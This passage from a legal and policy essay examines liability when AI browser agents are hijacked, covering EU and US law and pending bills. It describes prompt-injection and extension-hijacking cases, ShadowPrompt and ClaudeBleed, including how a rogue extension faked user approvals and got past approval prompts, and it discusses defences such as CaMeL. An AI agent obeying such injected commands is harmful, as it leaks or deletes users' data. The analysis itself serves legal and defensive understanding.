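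Arkose also has a defence under Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component maker if the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design. It could argue that the extension was unsafe because Anthropic had designed it to trust every address ending in claude.ai. A claimant could avoid this defence by treating the CAPTCHA as a defective product in its own right. No court has yet decided which view is correct. The claim against Anthropic is much simpler, because a product's maker is also liable for defective components connected to the product within the maker's control.

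Google makes Chrome, which is also a product, but Chrome appears to have worked as intended. The small business owner who installed the extension is not a maker, because the owner made nothing. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be a maker under Article 4(10)(c), which might apply to Binance's internal tool. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's agent outside that company's control and then supplies the modified version also takes on a maker's duties.

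Some skills for agents may fall outside the rules, because the recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a skill may be little more than a page of written instructions. A court would have to decide whether a text that directs an agent is software or information.

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the public at large, so a particular user's expectations don't matter. Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A recital adds that a cybersecurity vulnerability can by itself make a product defective.

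ShadowPrompt would probably meet this test. People are entitled to expect that a random website can't give orders to an agent logged in to their email. Anthropic's warnings would not help it much, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The January repair would not prove the claimant's case either, because under Article 7(3) the release of a better version is not enough to show that the earlier one was defective.

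Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the agent. This could matter in a case like the attack Forever Security demonstrated, in which a malicious browser extension altered the page through which AI assistants received their instructions. People who use browser extensions often install several. A vendor that designs an agent to obey whatever arrives through such a page would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

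Ordinary prompt injection is a much closer case. A vendor could argue that the public can't expect immunity because it is widely known that no browser agent has it. A claimant could answer that people are at least entitled to expect that a line of white text won't make an agent forward their private messages. The directive doesn't settle the point. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the German law, Nicolas (2026) expects the courts to work out when a software fault justifies compensation. Until they do, strict liability for prompt injection will depend on an uncertain standard.

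### What a victim must prove

Even under strict liability, Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In ShadowPrompt, Koi's published account would be strong evidence of the defect. The causal link would be harder to prove, because the victim saw nothing and criminals have other ways to get into an email account, such as using a stolen password.

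Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The claimant might start with a browser history showing a visit to the attacker's page, an old version of the extension, and strange emails sent a few seconds after the visit. The court could then order Anthropic to produce any records of the instructions its servers received at that moment. It can also require the company to present the evidence clearly, rather than hand over a million lines of raw logs.

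If the company fails to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. That presumption would be less useful in a case like ShadowPrompt, where the defect is easier to prove than the cause of the harm, which the missing logs would show. Two other presumptions deal with causation. Under one of them, Article 10(3), a court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. The recitals base this mainly on similar cases, and ShadowPrompt has no known victims whose cases could be compared.

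Article 10(4) is probably more useful. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite the disclosure, faces excessive difficulty proving it, particularly because of technical complexity. The recitals give AI as an example and say that the claimant need not explain how the system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", so a Finnish court might accept evidence that a German court would find insufficient.

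Victims also have three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, although claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

### Updates, unknown defects and criminals

Makers of physical goods can escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. Article 11(2) largely removes this defence for software that the maker still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. A maker is therefore liable if an update introduces a flaw, or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. Under the recitals, this does not create a duty to issue updates, but a maker that stops issuing them can still be liable for the resulting harm.

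A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and the recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. In ShadowPrompt, few of the people who still had an old version of the extension could fairly be called negligent, because the flaw did not become public until March.

A maker also has a defence under Article 11(1)(e) if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so it doesn't matter that the company was unaware of the defect. An outside researcher found the ShadowPrompt flaws using knowledge common in the security industry, so neither Anthropic nor Arkose could plausibly use the defence.

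The defence would not help vendors with prompt injection either. It covers defects that nobody could discover, and vendors discovered this one long ago. Their inability to fix it is relevant only to how much safety the public can expect. Countries may depart from the defence in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), an overview by lawyers at Covington updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out.

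The rule on third parties matters most for hijacked agents. Under Article 13(1), a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals apply this to a person who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A vendor therefore can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker, as a deployer sued in California might try to do. The rule makes sense because security features exist to withstand attackers, and if an attack excused the maker, it would escape liability when those features failed.

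### Several makers and their contracts

If Anthropic and Arkose were both liable, the victim could claim the whole amount from either under Article 12(1). The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The victim would not have to work out whether the broad rule or the forgotten CAPTCHA contributed more, and could sue whichever company was easier to reach. When the makers are outside the EU, as these two are, the victim can also claim from an EU importer or a maker's appointed representative in the EU.

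Article 15 of the directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. A cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The recitals also forbid national laws that set a financial ceiling on liability.

However, the ban protects only the injured person. Article 15 does not stop an AI vendor from compensating a bystander and then reclaiming the money from a small business under an indemnity like OpenAI's. The business would have to challenge the indemnity under ordinary contract law.

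### Four losses

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim for them. This excludes many of the losses a hijacked agent is likely to cause.

Physical injury is the clearest case for compensation. Suppose an attacker uses a hijacked agent to cancel a user's repeat order for heart medicine, and the user ends up in hospital. Article 6(1)(a) covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The vendor would owe medical costs, lost wages and, if national law provides for it, compensation for pain. The injured person need not be a customer, so if the user had been managing a parent's prescriptions, the parent could claim.

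If the agent deletes the user's family photos instead, Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction of data that the user does not use for professional purposes, but the compensation may be small. The vendor must pay the cost of recovering the files, but a person who can restore them free from a backup may have no financial loss. If the photos are permanently lost, their value is mostly sentimental, and under the directive, national law determines whether a victim can be compensated for that kind of loss.

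The exclusion for professional data is stricter than the one for property. A file used both for work and at home is excluded, even though a laptop used the same way is covered. A wedding photographer who used some family pictures in a portfolio could lose the claim for those pictures. PocketOS would have no claim for its database, because the data was professional and PocketOS is a company.

The directive probably would not cover an emptied bank account. This is pure economic loss, meaning a loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property, and under the recitals such a loss should not by itself trigger liability. A claimant might argue that money in an account is property, but the recitals make that difficult. The customer who paid a forged invoice has the same problem. Both victims would have to rely on other law, such as a contract or the ordinary rules on carelessness.

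The directive doesn't cover leaked business mail, because the thief copies the messages without destroying them, and the recitals distinguish a leak from the destruction of data. The data is also professional, and companies can't claim under the directive. People whose personal details appear in the messages may have a claim under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

Most of the abuses that Koi listed would lead to a leak or a fraud, so the directive would make Anthropic strictly liable for a flaw like ShadowPrompt but leave the most likely victims without compensation. Van Sparrentak's exploding charger is a good comparison for the injury and, up to a point, the deleted photos, but not for money stolen from a bank account. To make AI companies answer for hijacked agents as charger makers answer for explosions, lawmakers would have to extend strict liability to financial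 loss, and reviving the withdrawn directive would not do that.

### Cost, security research and insurance

Small developers have reason to worry about the new rules. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and was about to release an email app, thinks they matter more than the AI Act for small software firms. A large vendor can pay for lawyers and testing, but a single serious claim could put someone who sells a browser extension for a few euros out of business. The new law also removes the €500 deductible for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

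The EU responded by giving small developers limited protection. The rules do not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defects. Article 12(2) also allows a larger company to agree not to try to recover compensation from a small firm that supplies it with a software component. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. Germany reasoned that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

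These measures protect small developers less than they appear to. An agreement with a larger company does not stop an injured person from suing the small firm directly. A free tool can still count as commercial, for example if the developer collects personal data in return. The directive's exclusion of financial loss probably protects small developers most. Without it, a software extension that exposed thousands of bank accounts could leave its maker owing many times what it could pay. Extending the directive to cover fraud victims' financial losses would therefore considerably strengthen this objection.

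Another objection is that liability could slow down security research. If a report of a flaw can become evidence in court, a company may be less willing to invite such reports or admit that they are correct. The directive partly addresses this, since neither an update nor a recall is enough to prove a defect. Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for flaws. Under a rule based on carelessness, a company that knew about a flaw and left it open is worse off than one that never looked. When liability doesn't depend on knowledge, refusing to look offers no such advantage and leaves the flaw open for longer. A company might still prefer that researchers keep quiet, because a published report like Koi's can supply much of the evidence a claimant needs.

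The objection about insurance has the least satisfactory answer. Insurers can price kettle fires because they happen separately and at a fairly steady rate. A flaw in a popular agent exposes millions of people on the same day, and insurers have little experience to estimate the cost from. The 1985 law let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries caused by identical products, but the new one does not. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software defects and lost data, which suggests that many companies can't assume they do. Article 20 of the new law requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

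## The case for holding makers liable only for carelessness

To recover money from a company whose software flaw let a criminal hijack an agent, American victims would usually have to show that the company was careless, because they can't count on a law like Europe's. Lawyers call this a negligence claim, meaning a claim that the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A company that took reasonable care and still shipped a flaw would owe nothing.

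### Why carelessness may be the better test

Every large program has flaws, even if its vendor reviews the code, pays outsiders to look for mistakes and repairs them quickly. Strict liability makes that vendor pay for every loss the flaws cause. Under a fault rule, it pays nothing once it has met the standard of care. The last bit of care needed to meet the standard can therefore save it a great deal of money, which gives it a strong incentive to test, patch and warn.

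Agents also benefit people who never pay for them. If an agent pays its owner's bills on time, the owner's suppliers gain, but Anthropic can't charge them. A vendor that has to pay for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may raise its price too far, or withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. This is a fair answer to the argument that an agent's price should cover the losses it causes, but it doesn't justify leaving the customer who lost $8,000 to a forged invoice to bear that loss for other people's benefit.

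Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its agent. That is harder than winning under strict liability, but Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

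Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Companies that host or deploy a model may deserve some of the responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm. Lior's view is compatible with holding makers liable only for carelessness, since a lab can be the first company a victim sues and still owe money only if it was careless.

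### What a victim must prove

A negligence claim requires that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is easiest to establish for physical injuries. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the modern rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car. Before that case, only the dealership that bought a defective car could sue the manufacturer. Afterwards, drivers and pedestrians injured by the car could sue too. Hijacked agents mostly cause financial losses and breaches of privacy, and courts are less willing to find a duty to prevent those.

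To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting Claude's browser extension to one trusted address would have taken $5,000 of engineers' time. If the broader rule carried a 1% chance of an attack costing users $3 million, the expected loss was $30,000, six times the cost of the precaution. Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody knew the real probability in advance, but the formula shows why a defendant's failure to take a cheap precaution is strong evidence of carelessness.

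The formula gives a much less definite answer for prompt injection, because no precaution removes the risk. A vendor can reduce the risk by giving the agent less access or having it ask for approval more often, but both make the agent less useful, and that loss is much of the burden.

The victim must also connect the loss to the breach. Lior argues that "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data, because a car seldom runs a red light unless something has gone wrong with it. The inference is weaker when an agent forwards private email to a stranger, because the cause might be a careless design, a stolen password, or a prompt injection that got past every reasonable defence. A victim could rule out most of the alternatives with Koi's account of ShadowPrompt and a record of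 visiting the attacker's page, but a victim of an unpublished flaw would have no such account to rely on.

### Design defects and the meaning of "product"

American law also has product liability, but for most software it is close to negligence. Sharkey explains that strict liability best fits manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle explode. The ShadowPrompt flaw was instead a mistake in the design, since every copy of the affected extension trusted the same addresses.

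For design defects, most courts weigh the risks of the design against its benefits. The 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that doesn't bind courts, also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product's useful features. Fewer courts have adopted this stricter test. Under either test, the jury considers much the same evidence as in a negligence case, because a sensible designer would usually have rejected a design that fails. The main difference is that the jury judges the product instead of the designer's conduct, so the claimant has less need for internal emails and meeting notes.

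ShadowPrompt's victims could point to an obvious alternative design, the one Anthropic adopted in January 2026, which accepts prompts only from the exact address claude.ai. But in US federal court, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove carelessness or a defect. They can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that, but Anthropic could hardly do so.

Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Sharkey describes two California courts that reached opposite conclusions about social media platforms. A state court found the platforms too unlike a "static thing" to be products, while a federal court examined individual features and allowed claims about several of them. The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a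 Product* notes that the court let a product liability claim proceed. The case then settled, so no appeal court tested the ruling. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) still described courts as unsure whether AI models are products.

Sharkey would resolve the disagreement by asking whether the software is mass-produced. Software that millions of people receive in the same form, such as ChatGPT or Claude, would be a product, while an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's work would look more like a service. Claude's extension, with three million users, would easily count as a product. That classification would also help a claimant against Arkose, because courts have applied product liability to component makers, including when the component maker was best placed to ensure safety. But for a design flaw, the claimant would still have to show something very close to carelessness.

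### When a criminal comes between the flaw and the harm

A vendor's most natural defence is that a criminal caused the harm. American courts sometimes accept it. A deliberate crime can be a "superseding cause", which breaks the legal link between someone's carelessness and the harm, even if the harm would not have happened without that carelessness.

The defence usually fails if the conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. Someone who fits a lock that any key will open can't blame the burglar, because a lock is there to stop burglars. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*, a 1970 case from Washington, D.C., an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of an apartment building. The landlord knew of earlier crimes there and had let security decline, and the appeals court held the landlord liable.

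The closest computer case is *Dittman v. UPMC*, decided by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in 2018. Thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a medical centre, and used some of it to file false tax returns. UPMC argued that it had no duty to guard against other people's crimes. The court disagreed because UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and, according to the employees, storing it online without adequate security. The same reasoning fits a vendor that connects an agent to a user's email and leaves a flaw that strangers can use to get in.

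Vendors would prefer to be compared with gun makers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty of care in marketing and distributing handguns. An AI vendor could argue that it, too, sells a lawful tool that criminals abuse. This argument is reasonable when a fraudster subscribes to an agent and tells it to write scam emails, but much weaker when a criminal hijacks an agent through a defect the vendor should have fixed.

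A claimant doesn't have to show that the vendor foresaw the exact attack. Anthropic, for example, need not have foreseen an attack through an obsolete CAPTCHA, as long as it could foresee outsiders trying to give its agent orders. It can't plausibly call hijacking unforeseeable, because it tells users that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

The same warnings also help the vendor defend against a claim that it failed to warn, and in many states a court can reduce the damages of a user who knew about a danger and took the risk anyway. But the warnings were about hidden instructions in the material Claude reads, and ShadowPrompt's victims had no way to act on them. They also wouldn't count against the customer who paid the forged invoice, because that customer never saw them. Under the Restatement, a warning doesn't excuse a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

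A German ruling from June 2026 suggests that judges may not readily accept general disclaimers. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. The case involved no attacker and doesn't bind American courts. But a user who can check a summary against its sources is better able to catch a problem than one whose agent obeys a stranger without showing any sign of it.

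### What reasonable care looks like

A court deciding how a careful maker behaves would find more material on ordinary software than on agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, has long told them to check that a message comes from exactly the address they expect. Anthropic's broader rule was convenient because it covered new subdomains automatically, but the extension needed to accept messages from only a few pages. There is a strong case that the original design was careless, because it went against published advice, a narrower rule would have been easy to use, and the agent had access to people's email.

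Anthropic's response to the report looks much better. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally given makers 90 days before it publishes its findings. Anthropic fixed the extension in 20 days. A prompt repair helps a company defend itself against someone harmed while it was working on the fix, but not against someone who says the flaw should never have been there.

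Anthropic's conduct in the later weeks is harder to defend. A jury would want to know why it didn't tell Arkose, its own supplier, in December, since people with old versions of the extension depended on Arkose's repair. Arkose acted quickly once it knew, so the case against it would depend on why an outdated version of the puzzle was still online.

A bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, can be evidence that a maker took care if the maker acts on the reports. Ignoring a report gives the claimant strong evidence of carelessness. A researcher can therefore change a company's legal position by reporting a flaw to it.

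Competitors' designs are also useful evidence, though that evidence is usually mixed. In Forever Security's demonstration, a malicious extension could direct the agents in four of the five products but not the one in Chrome. A claimant could present Chrome as the safer alternative. Google's rivals would answer that Chrome had other dangers, because the same extension could read files and turn on the camera there.

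### Why stolen money may go unpaid

Even a victim who proves carelessness may recover nothing, because the economic loss rule in most states generally bars negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as money lost to fraud. Courts worry that one mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. A power cut, for example, can cost every shop in a city a day's sales. Courts also expect businesses to deal with such risks in their contracts.

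The rule is a serious obstacle for the customer who paid the forged invoice. The $8,000 is pure economic loss, and the customer had no contract with Anthropic or Arkose that could have addressed the risk. The owner does have a contract with Anthropic, but courts often confine the owner's claim to that contract, subject to any limits in it.

Courts have disagreed over the rule in computer-security cases. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed employees to claim their financial losses because the duty to protect their data existed independently of any contract. In the same year, the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected banks' claims against Schnuck Markets, a supermarket chain, for the costs of a payment card breach. The banks and the chain belonged to card networks whose contracts already divided such losses. The invoice customer could make a decent argument that no contract divided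 this loss, but its success would depend on the state. American negligence law may therefore leave the same fraud victims without compensation as the new European directive does.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

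Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, lists the bill's four grounds for a claim: careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken express promise, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could also infer a defect from the incident itself, much as Lior suggests. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could matter to anyone facing a cap like OpenAI's.

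Linda Lipsen, head of the trial lawyers' group the American Association for Justice, said that under the bill victims could sue "just as they can with any other product". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Drug & Device Law blog objects that the bill's findings rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

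Two newer proposals respond to agents that break into other companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make developers pay if they did too little to restrict what their models can hack. This bill would do little for the victims of a hijack, because a ShadowPrompt attacker needed only Claude's ability to read and send email, not any hacking skill. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue, which the invoice customer needs.

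The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Yet according to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House's policy framework says developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools and asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability. If "misuse" includes exploiting a flaw, such a law would let vendors defend themselves by blaming the criminal attacker, which courts often refuse to allow. If it covers only customers who use a working tool for bad ends, victims of hijacked agents would lose no legal rights.

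Other proposals offer companies protection in return for good conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains the reasoning: a company has less reason to hide its problems if being open about them can't make it lose a lawsuit, so lawmakers can offer immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a version in June 2025 for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. The value of such a safe harbour depends on its conditions. Disclosing how a model works, for example, would not have told anyone which addresses the Claude extension trusted.

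Senators have also discussed a federal duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. The draft's wording could therefore decide whether California keeps its ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

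Democrats take control of Congress in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan will pursue liability legislation, but that any AI bill is unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could produce that much support.

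States have more room to act. The Future of Life Institute has written model legislation for them, including a bill that would classify frontier models as products and let victims claim the whole loss from any liable company in the chain. That bill focuses on the model, so it fits ShadowPrompt poorly, where the flaws were in an extension and a puzzle page. A 2018 Ohio law is a more relevant precedent. It gives a business a defence to certain data-breach claims if its security programme follows a recognised framework, such as those from NIST. A similar law for agents would give careful vendors certainty if the framework covered the software around the model.

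### Missing norms and costly proof

Critics of the fault standard object that hardly anyone knows what reasonable care means for an agent. Web developers have had decades to agree on how to check where a message came from, but nobody has agreed how often an agent should ask for approval or how many prompt injections a careful vendor may let through. A jury might excuse a bad design because every competitor used it.

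In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Likewise, if all the leading browser agents shared a dangerous design, that would not automatically excuse their makers.

Computer-security cases show how a standard can develop from voluntary guidance. In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a thief used a couple's password to take $26,500 from their credit line. Federal regulators had said in guidance that a password alone was inadequate for risky transactions. The court let the negligence claim go to trial, partly because the bank had been slow to act on that guidance. Guidance on agents from NIST or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could serve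 the same purpose. Courts can also recognise carelessness without a detailed code. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide in 2024, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim for gross negligence. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault.

The objection about the cost of proving carelessness is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the important decisions happen inside a few companies. American courts can order a company to hand over documents, but the victim needs lawyers and experts to make sense of them. Delta can afford that, but someone who lost $8,000 can't. Class actions spread the cost, except where users have agreed to arbitrate individually. Public officials can partly make up for this. Axios reports that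 more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Making carelessness cheaper to prove would not help the victim of a careful company. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, would keep fault for most cases and make an exception for the worst. Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that the common law is flexible enough for new technology. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected with AI cyber incidents. That would protect the patient whose hijacked agent cancels a prescription, but a person who loses savings to a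 prompt injection would still have no claim against a vendor that took every reasonable step to prevent it.

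## The case for holding browser and operating system makers responsible

Someone who can't recover money from a careful AI vendor may turn to the company whose software the agent ran on. Browsers and operating systems control which programs can open a file, which web pages can exchange data and what one extension can do to another, and AI vendors have to work within those limits.

The main argument for making Google, Microsoft or Apple responsible is that one change to their software can protect every agent that uses it. When Anthropic fixed its side of ShadowPrompt, only Claude's users benefited. If Google changed how Chrome passes messages to extensions, every agent that works through a Chrome extension could become safer with the next automatic update, including those from small developers who have never heard of the problem. The arguments about incentives and spreading losses apply to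 platform makers as much as to AI vendors.

### How agents get around the same-origin policy

The argument is strongest for boundaries that only a platform maker can set. The best known on the web is the same-origin policy, which Netscape introduced in its browser in 1995. An origin is a page's protocol (usually https), host name and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). A page can make the browser send a request to another origin, but its code can't read the reply unless that origin allows it. Chrome reinforces this with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes so that a bug in one process is less likely to expose another site's data.

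The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages but not the user. Someone can read an invoice number in Gmail and type it into a bookkeeping site, and an agent moves information in the same way. Borah points out that the policy relies on a human to decide what crosses between sites. When a hijacked agent copies a private message into an attacker's page, the browser can't easily distinguish this from a task the user requested.

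Writing for Google's Chrome security team, Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, can create "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation and local memory, the servers that run its model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet, where the attackers are. Harm comes from information moving between these zones without control. In a typical theft, hostile text enters the conversation from the internet, private data enters it from a site where the user is logged in, and the agent sends that data out in a web request. Information can also move from the conversation into a website. Trail of Bits used this to log a user into an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then type something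 private.

One proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the conversation. If the list was empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it held one origin, the agent could send requests only there. If it held two or more, the agent could send none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

This rule would block the cross-site leaks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, but it would also block the invoice errand. Each file counts as a separate origin, so the agent would have to stop as soon as it opened the first attached invoice. The rule would also miss attacks within a single site, such as a hidden instruction in an email that can make the agent forward other mail from the same inbox.

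CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that Trail of Bits also discuss, could stop that attack. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted material. Each piece of data has a label recording where it came from and who may receive it, and ordinary software checks these labels before the agent sends anything. A browser maker could impose the simpler rule on its own, but it would need Anthropic's help to impose CaMeL on Claude's extension, because the agent's developer has to divide the work between the two models.

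### The ClaudeBleed case

On 27 April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, told Anthropic that any other Chrome extension, even one that declared no permissions, could send commands to Claude's. After ShadowPrompt, Anthropic had narrowed its list of trusted addresses to claude.ai. But Chrome lets extensions add code to web pages, and messages from such code on a claude.ai page appear to come from claude.ai, so Claude's extension could not distinguish the added code from Anthropic's own.

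In LayerX's demonstrations, a rogue extension made Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider and copy private source code. It also made Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send out the summary and delete the sent message. Claude asked for approval before sensitive steps, but the extension could give that approval itself. It could also change the labels on a page so that a file-sharing button looked harmless to Claude.

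Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew about the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. The 6 May release kept that part and added new approval requests. LayerX got around these requests by starting Claude in the mode that acts without asking. Finding this workaround took three hours according to *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter commentary on browser agents, and under a day according to Borah. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*.

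The problem continued after the May release. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security, another security company, had found a related weakness. By then Anthropic allowed outside messages to start only nine fixed tasks, so a rogue extension could no longer write its own instructions. It could still fake a click that started one of those tasks, such as reading the user's email. By default the user had to approve the task, but it ran silently for anyone who had turned approvals off. Anthropic had told Manifold in May that the underlying issue "remains open pending a complete fix", and The Hacker News found the same code in the version released on 7 July. In September, Borah described ClaudeBleed as closed.

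As with ShadowPrompt, better resistance to prompt injection helps little here. Anthropic's August announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that no attack attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in its current test with all safeguards running, and that 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But the test covers instructions hidden in web content, not messages that appear to come from the user.

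### Whose mistake was it?

Most of LayerX's report blames Anthropic. Chrome gave the extension the address each message came from, and Anthropic treated that address as proof of who had sent it. LayerX recommends changes only to Claude's extension, such as requiring signed messages and tying each approval to one specific action. The July weakness supports blaming Anthropic even more clearly, because Chrome marks whether a click came from a person or from code, and Claude's extension did not check the mark.

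The other reading is that Chrome should not let one extension interfere with another in this way. LayerX argues that the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security model", because an extension with no declared permissions gained all the powers of Claude's extension. On this view, each new AI vendor has to discover for itself that a message that appears to come from its own website may have been sent by someone else. The attack that Forever Security demonstrated in September supports this view, since it reached the AI assistants in five products through the same general weakness. When several experienced companies make similar mistakes, the software they all rely on may be too easy to misuse.

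Google could stop Chrome extensions from altering pages that control an agent, as it already does for the Chrome Web Store. But ad blockers, password managers and tools for disabled users all work by altering pages. If any website could use this protection, owners who depend on advertising would use it to stop ad blockers. Google would therefore have to decide which sites qualified, giving it new power over other companies' products.

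The accounts by LayerX, CyberScoop and The Hacker News include no response from Google. Google would probably answer that Chrome worked as designed, and for ClaudeBleed that is a good answer. Extensions have long altered web pages, and Anthropic could have allowed for this when it decided which messages to trust. The case against Google gets stronger as similar attacks accumulate, because a design that was reasonable when extensions blocked advertisements may no longer be so now that a page can direct an agent that sends email.

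### What browsers and operating systems offer agents

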